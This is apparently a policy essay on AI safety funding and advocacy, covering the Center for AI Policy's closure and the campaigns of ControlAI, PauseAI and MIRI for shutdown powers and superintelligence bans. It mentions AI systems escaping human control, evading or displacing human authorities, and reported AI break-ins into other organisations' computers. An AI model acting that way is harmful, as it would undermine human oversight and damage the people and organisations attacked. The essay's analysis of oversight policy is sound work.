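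Coefficient Giving's update on its AI spending, from about September 2026, is much more urgent. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that transformative AI may arrive soon, that the world isn't ready, and that "people who've been taking short timelines to powerful AI seriously are looking increasingly correct". The update names no grant for a pause campaign, a treaty or lobbying, but it describes only a few of the year's grants, so the omission doesn't prove that Coefficient Giving refused to fund such work. However, Muehlhauser had defended the preference for talent and basic knowledge partly because it was uncertain when the worst risks might arrive. If Coefficient Giving now thinks they may be only a few years away, that defence is weaker.

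## Why did the Center for AI Policy run out of money?

Several AI safety funders turned down the Center for AI Policy in 2025. Its director then published two of their rejection letters and wrote at length about why he thought the funders were wrong. A former colleague wrote a post-mortem that was more critical of the Center. This much disclosure is unusual, because funders rarely explain a refusal in public and the groups they refuse rarely publish the letters.

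### From a "stop button" to private audits

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Lightspeed Grants, a programme that made quick grants, and some private donors paid for its launch. At the time, the Center described its aim as building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government, through the licences, hardware monitoring and shutdown powers described earlier. Much of the original team left soon after the first professionals arrived that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer hired to write legislation, became director.

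The Center published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later it revised the bill to suit Republicans, so that it relied more on private auditors and less on a federal agency. The revised bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to pay for an independent audit. A small government office would check the audit and could block the system's release. Some companies already hire outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators have little bargaining power and often see only a preview version of the system. Companies would find it harder to ignore an evaluator whose doubts could delay a release.

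The bill would also let groups of people sue if an AI disaster had cost them at least $1 billion. Wholesalers that sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales. The emergency powers were for dangers that unfold over days or weeks, such as an AI system escaping human control. Congress could pass an ordinary law to deal with slower dangers, and no government could react in time to much faster ones. Green-Lowe thought the government would need at least several months to build the capacity for a shutdown from scratch.

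The Center also worked on smaller measures. Its 2025 plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and safety planning by AI developers. It submitted 15 proposals for that year's defence and spending bills, and it endorsed about a dozen bills by members of Congress. One of these bills would have spent $5 million helping companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it.

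### What the Center achieved

The Center never had more than ten full-time employees, but by May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, most of them in its second year. It had also run briefings for staffers and brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate the risks of AI.

Green-Lowe claims that three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power or making safety officials financially independent. He doesn't name the offices, because doing so would break Washington's norms of confidentiality, and none of the bills passed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the edits mattered. He also credits the Center with improving press coverage, which had often portrayed AI safety groups as pawns of billionaires. A reviewer of the post-mortem suggested another explanation, that journalists turned their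 attention to the AI industry once its power in Washington became clear.

The Center hoped that Congress would already know and trust its main bill when a disaster or a mass movement forced lawmakers to act, as the September 2001 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. It didn't expect the bill to pass in any particular year. Green-Lowe thought the AI safety movement had wasted one such opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but the movement had no bill to offer. This strategy is hard to evaluate after two years, because the Center might have looked just as unsuccessful even if it was well prepared for a crisis.

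### From easy money to none

In 2024 the Center could raise money faster than it could hire. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's pay for them took one hour. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center more than once.

The Center for AI Policy's funding fell by more than half in 2025. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. By May it had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe lists eight funders that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI.

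He didn't think the Center could shrink. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he argued that the lobbyists needed policy experts, organisers and a press officer to support them. So he had to ask individual donors for a very large sum at short notice. One donor gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight, which would have kept the Center running for about two days.

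The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for reviewing important bills confidentially and supporting its volunteer network. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

### The funders' reasons

In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised the Center's policy ideas and said its lobbying record was better than the funder had first thought. But it doubted the Center's "political aptitudes" and didn't think the record was strong enough. It said it had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce". It added that several other advocacy groups were now doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

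Longview wrote that the Center was doing good work, but that Longview's donors had too many promising projects to fund them all. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, sent the Center a standard rejection in 2024. One of the fund's managers later told Green-Lowe that the Center seemed to be confusing ordinary AI failures with the danger of human extinction, and he worried that it would give up honesty to gain influence.

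No one objected to the bill's severity in these replies. The manager complained that the Center might water down its message, and we would expect the opposite complaint from a funder that wanted incremental policy. However, a rejection letter may leave out the real reason, and "heightened sensitivities" could mean a fear of bold demands or of politics in general.

The number of refusals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a few well-connected critics could have produced most of them. Some funders told Green-Lowe that they had heard from others that the Center wasn't a good use of money, and one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe later blamed funders for relying far too heavily on the fact that the Center's first chief executive, Thomas Larsen, had lost interest in the project, mostly for private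 reasons.

### Green-Lowe's explanation

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts that began with the appeal for money, Green-Lowe argues that grantmakers prefer research because most of them used to be researchers. When they want advice about politics, he says, they often ask friends who are new to Washington, perhaps on a first fellowship in Congress. They also don't have to record when they reject an expert's advice, or why.

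This could well have hurt the Center, but it doesn't explain everything. The Long-Term Future Fund manager with the lowest opinion of political advocacy had worked at the Center until February 2024, and he found advocacy unpromising despite that firsthand experience. A lasting preference for research also doesn't explain why money was plentiful in 2024 and scarce in 2025, since the grantmakers' backgrounds hadn't changed. A decline in the Center's reputation, deserved or not, fits the timing better.

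Green-Lowe's second complaint is that AI safety funders judge applications without clear written criteria. Open Philanthropy published a list of six things it considered, including an applicant's track record, judgment, awareness of risks and the cost of its plans. But it weighed them "holistically", and Green-Lowe could find at most three of the six reflected in Open Philanthropy's letter. The Long-Term Future Fund scores each application from −5 to +5 and approves it if the average score is high enough. Green-Lowe thinks this only turns a general impression into a number.

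Green-Lowe complains that AI safety funders are too unlike traditional foundations, whereas the usual complaint about foundations is that their procedures make the groups they fund more moderate. He searched the public biographies of staff at five funders and found nobody working on AI safety grants who had previously made grants at a mainstream philanthropy. He thinks AI safety funders choose better causes than traditional foundations do, but are worse at choosing among applicants within a cause.

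However, informality hurts research organisations as well as advocates. Apart Research also said that it had received little feedback from Open Philanthropy and had missed chances to answer the funder's doubts. The Center had itself benefited from informality a year earlier, when donors wrote large cheques after talking for half an hour.

### How a scoring rubric would work

Before joining the Center, Green-Lowe spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties. Applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. A housing programme could get up to eight points for providing the number of apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. If a result couldn't be counted, independent judges scored a detailed description of it. The organisers averaged the judges' scores and then published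 the ranking of every application.

Green-Lowe wants AI safety funders to do something similar. A funder would announce its goals, budget and deadline, publish its criteria and their weights, score each application, and tell every applicant its score and the reasons for it. Grantmakers could overrule the scores if they explained why in writing. He estimates that Open Philanthropy spends more than $100 million a year on AI governance, and calculates that a twentieth of a normal overhead budget would pay for at least $600,000 of work on rubrics.

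One grantmaker objected that groups would chase points. If the rubric rewarded meetings with congressional staff, a group could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answers that the rubric should also score the quality of the meetings. He compares it to a restaurant inspector's checklist, which works because the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. His answer is reasonable for a million-dollar grant, since few groups would bother to game a detailed rubric.

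Choosing the weights is harder, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a briefing prevented the way a shelter can count the people in its beds. Green-Lowe himself argues that grantmakers can't learn from experience which grants work. But the people who write a rubric would have the same problem, because they would have to guess which countable results reduce the danger.

The table shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose one group lobbies for audits while another prepares a law and a plan for shutting down AI systems in a crisis. Reviewers give each group a percentage on three criteria, and the funder considers two ways of dividing ten points among the criteria.

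| Criterion | Audit group | Shutdown group | Points available, version 1 | Points available, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits accepted by congressional offices | 75% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| Repeat meetings with senior staff | 100% | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| Quality of the crisis plan | 0% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Audit group's total | | | 7 | 3.5 |
| Shutdown group's total | | | 4 | 7 |

The audit group wins under the first version and the shutdown group wins under the second, although neither group's work has changed.

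Funders would probably choose something like the first version, because meetings and edits are easier to count than preparation for an emergency. The post-mortem supports this guess. Tristan Williams, the former research fellow at the Center who wrote it, thinks funders already favour groups with immediate, concrete results, and that this puts ambitious advocacy at a severe disadvantage. He and Green-Lowe both think funders undervalued the Center, but a rubric that rewarded quick results would worsen the disadvantage Williams describes.

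Formal rounds would also make grants slower, but a published rubric would make a funder's preferences easier to see. If the rubric gave no points for work on a shutdown law, applicants could object, or at least stop wasting months on an application. If the funder also published the scores of rejected groups, outsiders could test for bias, for example by checking whether staff kept overruling the scores of groups that wanted a pause. Groups that want urgent action might therefore gain from a public rubric even if they did badly under its first version, because they could argue about the weights.

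### The post-mortem

When Williams began writing, he believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. He changed his mind after people who knew the funding world told him that the Center's own failings had mattered more.

They mentioned the Center's hiring most often. The Center had grown too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and it still lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation only partly fixed this. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the Center's mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One told Williams that they had become less hopeful about passing major legislation in the next few years, weren't excited about the team and didn't feel suited to advocacy. Williams wrote that he wouldn't blame a funder for counting the departures against the Center.

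He also noticed that several other advocacy groups had started without obvious trouble raising money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide influenced by his post, repeats his judgment that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was not especially short of money.

Williams still thinks funders set the bar for advocacy too high. As he understands it, they expect outstanding leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Congress, because they fear that a clumsy group could do lasting harm. It might make AI safety a partisan issue, help to pass a flawed law that Congress never repeals, or use up attention that a better group needs. If the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, as Green-Lowe estimates, one bad meeting could take up all of that time.

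Williams replies that a good event can increase a lawmaker's interest. Representative Bill Foster attended the Center's demonstrations and has since gone to other events on AI safety, though he may have come to the first one because he was already interested. On partisanship, Williams points out that the Center worked with both parties and that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. He accepts that these risks justify a higher bar for advocacy than for research, but not one as high as funders have set.

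His account deserves some weight because he admits faults in a group he worked for and admired. But he had little to do with its fundraising, and some of his sources may have been repeating the same rumours that reached the funders.

### Was the Center too urgent for its funders?

The Center chose not to campaign for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce it. But when the Center's staff raised the idea with congressional staffers, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Talking about audits got them invited back. Green-Lowe preferred making some progress towards a "marginally helpful policy" to making almost none towards the best one.

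By his account, the Center moderated its demands in response to Congress. The timing of the revised bill fits this, since the Center published it after Open Philanthropy had decided against a grant. The Center also said the revised bill was meant to appeal to Republicans. The revision could still have been partly meant to win over other donors, but nobody involved has said so.

The Center's programme was incremental only in comparison with a moratorium. Its proposed power to block new systems went far beyond anything Congress was seriously considering, and Green-Lowe left more moderate bills to groups like Americans for Responsible Innovation. Williams does accuse funders, in a footnote, of concentrating on small, achievable wins even within advocacy and neglecting bills that could deal with the danger fully.

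The grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation are the best evidence for that accusation. Open Philanthropy funded a group that lobbied for milder laws and refused one that lobbied for stricter ones, though both were 501(c)(4)s that wanted to reduce risks from AI. But the groups also differed in size and experience. Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team working on the issue and people who had made policy before, while the Center had begun with novices and then lost several of them. With only one pair of groups to compare, we can't tell which difference mattered to Open Philanthropy.

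The closure is better evidence of how funders treat advocacy compared with research than of whether they prefer incremental policy. Open Philanthropy said it held 501(c)(4) groups to a higher standard, and its later grants fit that. In a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a reader lists five policy grants of more than $1 million each that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made in 2025, including one to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks. The poster replied that all the recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3)s. So the funder was willing to pay for policy work and some advocacy, but money for unrestricted lobbying was much harder to get. The Center would have faced the same obstacle if it had asked only for whistleblower protection.

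### Has anyone replaced it?

Williams hoped somebody would start a "CAIP 2.0", a lobbying group that would speak frankly about catastrophe and write strong legislation. He compiled a package of the Center's internal documents to help, and several people told him they liked the idea. But in August 2026 the Center's website still carried the notice that most of its work had stopped, and no direct successor seems to have appeared.

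Other groups do parts of the Center's job. ControlAI talks to members of Congress about extinction at least as bluntly as the Center did, though it wants a worldwide ban. The Secure AI Project writes safety bills, but for state legislatures. The Sanders–Casar bill now before Congress is stricter than anything the Center proposed. None of these replaces the Center's main project, a federal licensing law, with independent audits and emergency powers, that a legislator from either party could introduce after a disaster.

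## Do groups with other donors ask for more, and do they get it?

The Center for AI Policy closed after professional funders turned it down. ControlAI and PauseAI demand much more than the Center did and have campaigned mostly on money from private donors. MIRI, which also relies on individual donors, has recently turned to public campaigning. The last three groups all want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so their results give some idea of how much groups making this demand can achieve without Coefficient Giving or a legacy foundation as a main funder.

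### ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI started in October 2023 and had 9 to 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026. Its head, Andrea Miotti, rejects anything short of a worldwide ban on superintelligence. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction.

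ControlAI's strategy is called the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff write policies that would prevent superintelligence, then try to brief everyone who could influence the decision, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. They track lawmakers through a kind of sales funnel, counting how many agree to a briefing, sign a statement, speak publicly and finally take action in parliament. ControlAI says this lets inexperienced staff do the work. In Canada, one employee who had never worked in policy briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI followed.

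ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a nonprofit without charity status in Britain, so its donors get no tax deduction in either country. The tax rules on foundations and lobbying could by themselves explain why its money comes from private donors.

### Alfour's case against respectability

Alfour, who designed the plan, based his 2026 complaint about respectability partly on advice ControlAI had received. Experts had told the group that extinction and binding rules were outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Some advised it to work on current problems instead.

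Alfour thinks these experts misjudged what was difficult. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence, but they need little persuading once somebody explains the danger plainly. Getting their attention is harder, and so is finding something useful that each of them can do. He concludes that policy groups should inform every politician about the risk of extinction before worrying about compromises.

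He also thinks people who fear extinction and work in AI policy are being dishonest if they don't make that fear clear to the politicians they meet. This moral argument would apply even if blunt warnings didn't work.

ControlAI, now known for its urgency, began more cautiously, with the short campaigns that Alfour says were meant to get its funding started. ControlAI has also said that its deepfakes campaign was sincere and that it narrowed its focus after refining its ideas. Both accounts can be true, since a group can care about deepfakes and also choose them because donors will pay. If Alfour is right, the need for money helped shape ControlAI's early agenda.

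But his remark doesn't show that donors wanted milder policy. A campaign against deepfakes can demand a strict law, so the need for money affected ControlAI's choice of subject more clearly than it affected how strict its demands were.

Other groups may have kept quiet about extinction for reasons unrelated to respectability or money. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, many people in the field feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some grounds, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. One reader of ControlAI's plans raised the same objection about governments, predicting that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become will want it for military use and social control. ControlAI replied that the founders of AI companies acted as entrepreneurs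 and researchers usually do, whereas democratic governments should be more cautious because they spread decisions among many people.

### What is a lawmaker's signature worth?

By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had signed its statement. A critic counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, about 5% of the 650 MPs. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of AI chatbots that same month, apparently without a comparable campaign. He also searched for public remarks on AI by five randomly chosen signatories. One of them, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or comments on other AI issues, such as deepfakes and the environmental effects of data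 centres.

Alfour replied that he had been writing about other groups' avoidance of the subject, not reporting on ControlAI's impact. He added that the campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords. The critic wasn't impressed, since the Lords debate several issues every working day. Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs companies a lot of money. This reader thought that getting attention might be enough for the first kind, but that the second would take genuine persuasion.

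The statement is much milder than ControlAI's own demand. It mentions the risk of extinction and says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but it asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The government had already promised that, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. An MP who wanted only compulsory safety audits could also sign.

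ControlAI separately counts the public declarations that lawmakers make about extinction or preventing superintelligence after one of its briefings. When it had 120 British supporters, it had recorded 21 declarations. Even if each came from a different supporter, fewer than one in five had made one.

Lake, at least, has since done much more than sign. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake wanted the government to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement. The following month, Davies (2026) announced in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake would open a debate of his own.

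### How does ControlAI compare with other campaigns?

The most detailed assessment of ControlAI's lobbying in Britain comes from lgonza and a co-author, who compared it with eight other British campaigns. They aren't independent of the group. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI was able to comment on their draft.

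They report that 125 lawmakers had signed the statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About three full-time staff had done most of the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, nearly half later signed. That is a high rate, though politicians who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't.

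According to the assessment, ControlAI recruited lawmakers about as fast as the best of the other campaigns, with fewer resources. This conclusion depends heavily on which lawmakers we count. The table compares ControlAI with the three campaigns whose figures are easiest to separate by chamber, using yearly averages calculated from the assessment's totals.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year | MPs per year for each member of staff working on Parliament |
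|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | 94 | About 35 | About 12 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 | 17 to 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 118 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

Each year, ControlAI recruited twice as many lawmakers as Zero Hour but the same number of MPs. It recruited far fewer MPs than the other two campaigns, and its three staff did not recruit unusually many per person, though the staffing figures are rough. Counting only MPs is a little unfair to ControlAI, because peers can also propose amendments and put pressure on ministers.

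The other campaigns also had an easier start. Polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson joined within ten days. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about a danger already widely accepted. When ControlAI began its briefings, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI did respectably to keep pace with Zero Hour on such an unfamiliar subject, and its result is evidence against the experts' claim that politicians couldn't be persuaded to listen to warnings about extinction.

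ControlAI has had far less access to ministers, who have more power over policy than the backbenchers it usually meets. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, but only about one with ControlAI.

### From a statement to a ban bill

In March 2026, ControlAI helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the group, draft an amendment to a government cyber security bill. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency, for example if an AI system seemed likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

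The UK government rejected a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, however, Wiblin sees signs that shutdown powers could win very large majorities from both parties in the US.

Sobel then introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, ControlAI had drafted it. The bill would outlaw AI systems that could seriously damage Britain's security by evading or displacing human authorities, and restrict the "precursors" that might help someone build them.

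Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Fifteen former ministers signed it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This partly answers the critic's doubts about the earlier statement, because these politicians endorsed a specific ban that the government opposes. But private members' bills rarely become law, and according to Mondaq, this one was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing.

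The bill also came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Some signatories might have wanted tougher rules after those incidents even if ControlAI had never briefed them. The group's earlier work probably still helped, because it meant a sympathetic MP had a draft bill ready when colleagues became worried.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could soon start to improve itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wants the G20 to agree on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and using AI for the public good. None is a ban on superintelligence, but he promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, which is close to part of what the letter asked for.

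Campaigners may deserve little credit for this. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who attributes the prime minister's new interest to a cyberattack on a government department and a letter from the AI Security Institute. Alfour's critic had suggested that supporting this institute might do more good than campaigning for a moratorium. If Ough is right, the institute influenced the prime minister more than a campaign for a ban had. Still, Burnham may have been more willing to listen to the institute because dozens of parliamentarians had already written to him.

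### What would $50 million a year buy?

ControlAI says it needs about $50 million a year to have a real chance of achieving an international ban. That is two and a half times the best guess given earlier for what the whole field spent on direct advocacy in a year, but less than 3% of the $1.8 billion forecast for AI safety funding in 2026.

The money would pay for about 18 people to brief members of the US Congress, which ControlAI thinks would be enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would more than triple the group's work in Britain and fund similar teams in the other G7 countries. About $16 million would go to advertising, which would buy roughly 1.8 billion views at a typical price of $9 per thousand, though the actual price could be a third of that or more than twice as high.

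ControlAI expects that people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. On its cautious estimate, ads spread evenly across American adults would reach each one about three times. So it would have to focus on a smaller group, perhaps a tenth of adults, and rely on them to influence politicians in places such as swing states.

ControlAI puts the chance of success at around 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million, and admits that these figures are mostly gut feeling. One reader thought them far too high and asked whether ControlAI had any record of accurate forecasts. The group's results don't show whether the estimates are right, because signing up backbenchers in Britain is very different from getting the United States and China to accept a treaty.

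A donor could think the odds were much lower than 10% and still give, since ControlAI believes success would prevent human extinction. A donor could also decline without objecting to the ban, because nobody can check whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. ControlAI's meetings and signatures are easy to count, but the counts are little help in estimating those odds.

### PauseAI

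PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. It thinks politicians need support from voters as well as briefings. At a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to provide that support by organising local groups, so that politicians hear regularly from constituents who care about AI.

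PauseAI says it has done this while spending less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, less than an eighth of what the Center for AI Policy needed. It had groups in more than 15 countries by mid-2026. Its German group had briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament, and its French group had over 100 paying members. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest so far, though it organised the march with groups that focus on AI's present harms.

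The march was tiny compared with those of most successful protest movements. PauseAI may not depend on the largest funders, but in June 2026 it said its money would run out in October. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand faster. With the larger sums, it would hire a fundraiser so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing".

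PauseAI has also become more professional without a large foundation pushing it to. Between late 2025 and mid-2026 it replaced a loose leadership of around 20 people with a small paid team that answers to a board. Local groups must now follow a code of conduct and can lose the right to use the PauseAI name. Sociologists who believe in channeling would expect such changes after foundation grants. PauseAI's organisers wanted them so that the movement could grow without drifting from its purpose, and they kept the demand for a pause.

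But they have adapted their message to the public. A campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with unemployment and moves on to catastrophe. If a foundation had paid for that slogan, critics might have cited it as evidence that the funder was softening the group's message.

Funders also have a reason to avoid PauseAI that is unrelated to its demand for a pause. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reports that the arrested man had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. It can't control everyone who joins a public forum, but a donor worried about bad publicity might prefer to fund a think tank, even one that also wanted a pause.

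### MIRI goes public

For many years MIRI's leaders saw persuading the public as a distraction. Its president, Nate Soares, has since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and toured to promote it. In March 2026 he spoke at a San Francisco protest against the AI race.

In February 2026, Soares and Yudkowsky also met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. That September, Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence. Under the House version, anyone who recklessly broke certain parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The timing suggests that the meeting may have influenced the bill, but Sanders had many other reasons to confront AI companies, and ControlAI had also been sharing a draft ban with congressional offices. In November,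 both versions of the bill were still in committee.

ControlAI admires the book but doubts that its success can be repeated, because nobody can publish a bestseller every week. A reader of Alfour's essay was more pessimistic, arguing that much more would have changed by now if the book had persuaded many of the important people who read it.

Congress seems more interested in measures between reporting duties and a ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, one of them through a full licensing system. These are close to what the Center for AI Policy wanted. Calls for a ban may have made such bills look moderate, though the radical flank experiments provide little evidence that they did.

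### Does talk of extinction persuade the public?

ControlAI's conversations with lawmakers suggest that a plain warning about extinction can win over a politician in a meeting, but evidence about the wider public is less encouraging. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14.

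These scores are relative to other topics, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The trial also ran before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine. But the trial did measure willingness to act, which a movement needs, and more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

In surveys by the Seismic Foundation, the share of people across five countries who worried about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This may mean that campaigners' message doesn't work or, as ControlAI believes, that too few people have heard it properly.

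In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that talk of extinction doesn't distract ordinary readers from problems such as bias or misinformation. Legislators have less time, though, and may still have to choose which problems to address.

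Advocates disagree about what to do with such findings. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that campaigners against extinction need those protesters as allies. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement built on those subjects would eventually drop extinction altogether. ControlAI refuses to support data centre moratoriums for a similar reason, although environmental harms moved people most in the British trial.

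A foundation that wanted drastic limits on AI could therefore have good reason to fund campaigns about jobs or children instead of extinction. Its grants alone would make it look like it was avoiding the most alarming subject.

### Did the donors come before the demands?

Groups that want a halt or a ban mostly rely on individual donors, as the earlier table of funders shows. One explanation is that these donors let groups say what they think. Another is that people who already want a ban start groups, fail to interest large funders or don't bother to ask them, and find unusual donors instead.

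PauseAI fits the second explanation. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, began by setting up an online forum in 2023, and its current chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked for two years without pay, mostly on building the French group. Both wanted a pause before much funding was available for advocating one. Private donors later helped the organisation survive, but they didn't make it bolder.

ControlAI is a mixed case. Miotti worked at an AI safety company before founding ControlAI, and the group talked about extinction, among other subjects, in its early campaigns. Donors then made it possible for the group to work on extinction alone. This seems to have freed it to pursue an aim its leaders already had, which is what we would expect if it had previously needed to censor itself.

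MIRI's change is harder to attribute to its donors. Transformer explains it as a late recognition that a few insiders couldn't solve the problem alone. We would need a record of MIRI's donations before and after the change to know whether money also contributed.

None of these groups started out wanting incremental policy for its own sake and then called for a ban after finding new donors. A case like that would be much better evidence that funding had been keeping a group from asking for more.

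Private donors can also create pressures. ControlAI treats it as a failure if its staff spend time on job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons. It has said that with $500 million a year it would like to fund other organisations, provided they were honest and open about superintelligence. Applicants would then have a reason to emphasise extinction, even if they didn't think it was the best way to win an argument.

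## Could incremental policy be the better answer to catastrophic risk?

A funder who pays for work on audits and turns down campaigns for a ban may have judged that audits would do more good. Defenders of that judgement make four claims: small laws build the offices and expertise that drastic action needs, a bad early law is hard to undo, drastic demands divide the parties, and nobody knows how large the danger is or when it will come. Critics can answer each claim separately, but their main reply is that a programme that needs ten years is no use if the danger comes in three.

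### Do small laws prepare governments for an emergency?

A government can't stop a dangerous training run if none of its officials knows that one is under way. Reporting laws give some officials a reason to find out. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes what it requires. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Officials who have read such reports for two years should be better at judging an emergency than officials hired during one.

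Small laws may also lead to larger ones. New York passed its RAISE Act, and in July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, which includes the first compulsory outside audit of AI developers in any state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar apart from the audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework, created without Congress. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November California published recommendations for further laws, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the stronger SB 1047 two years earlier.

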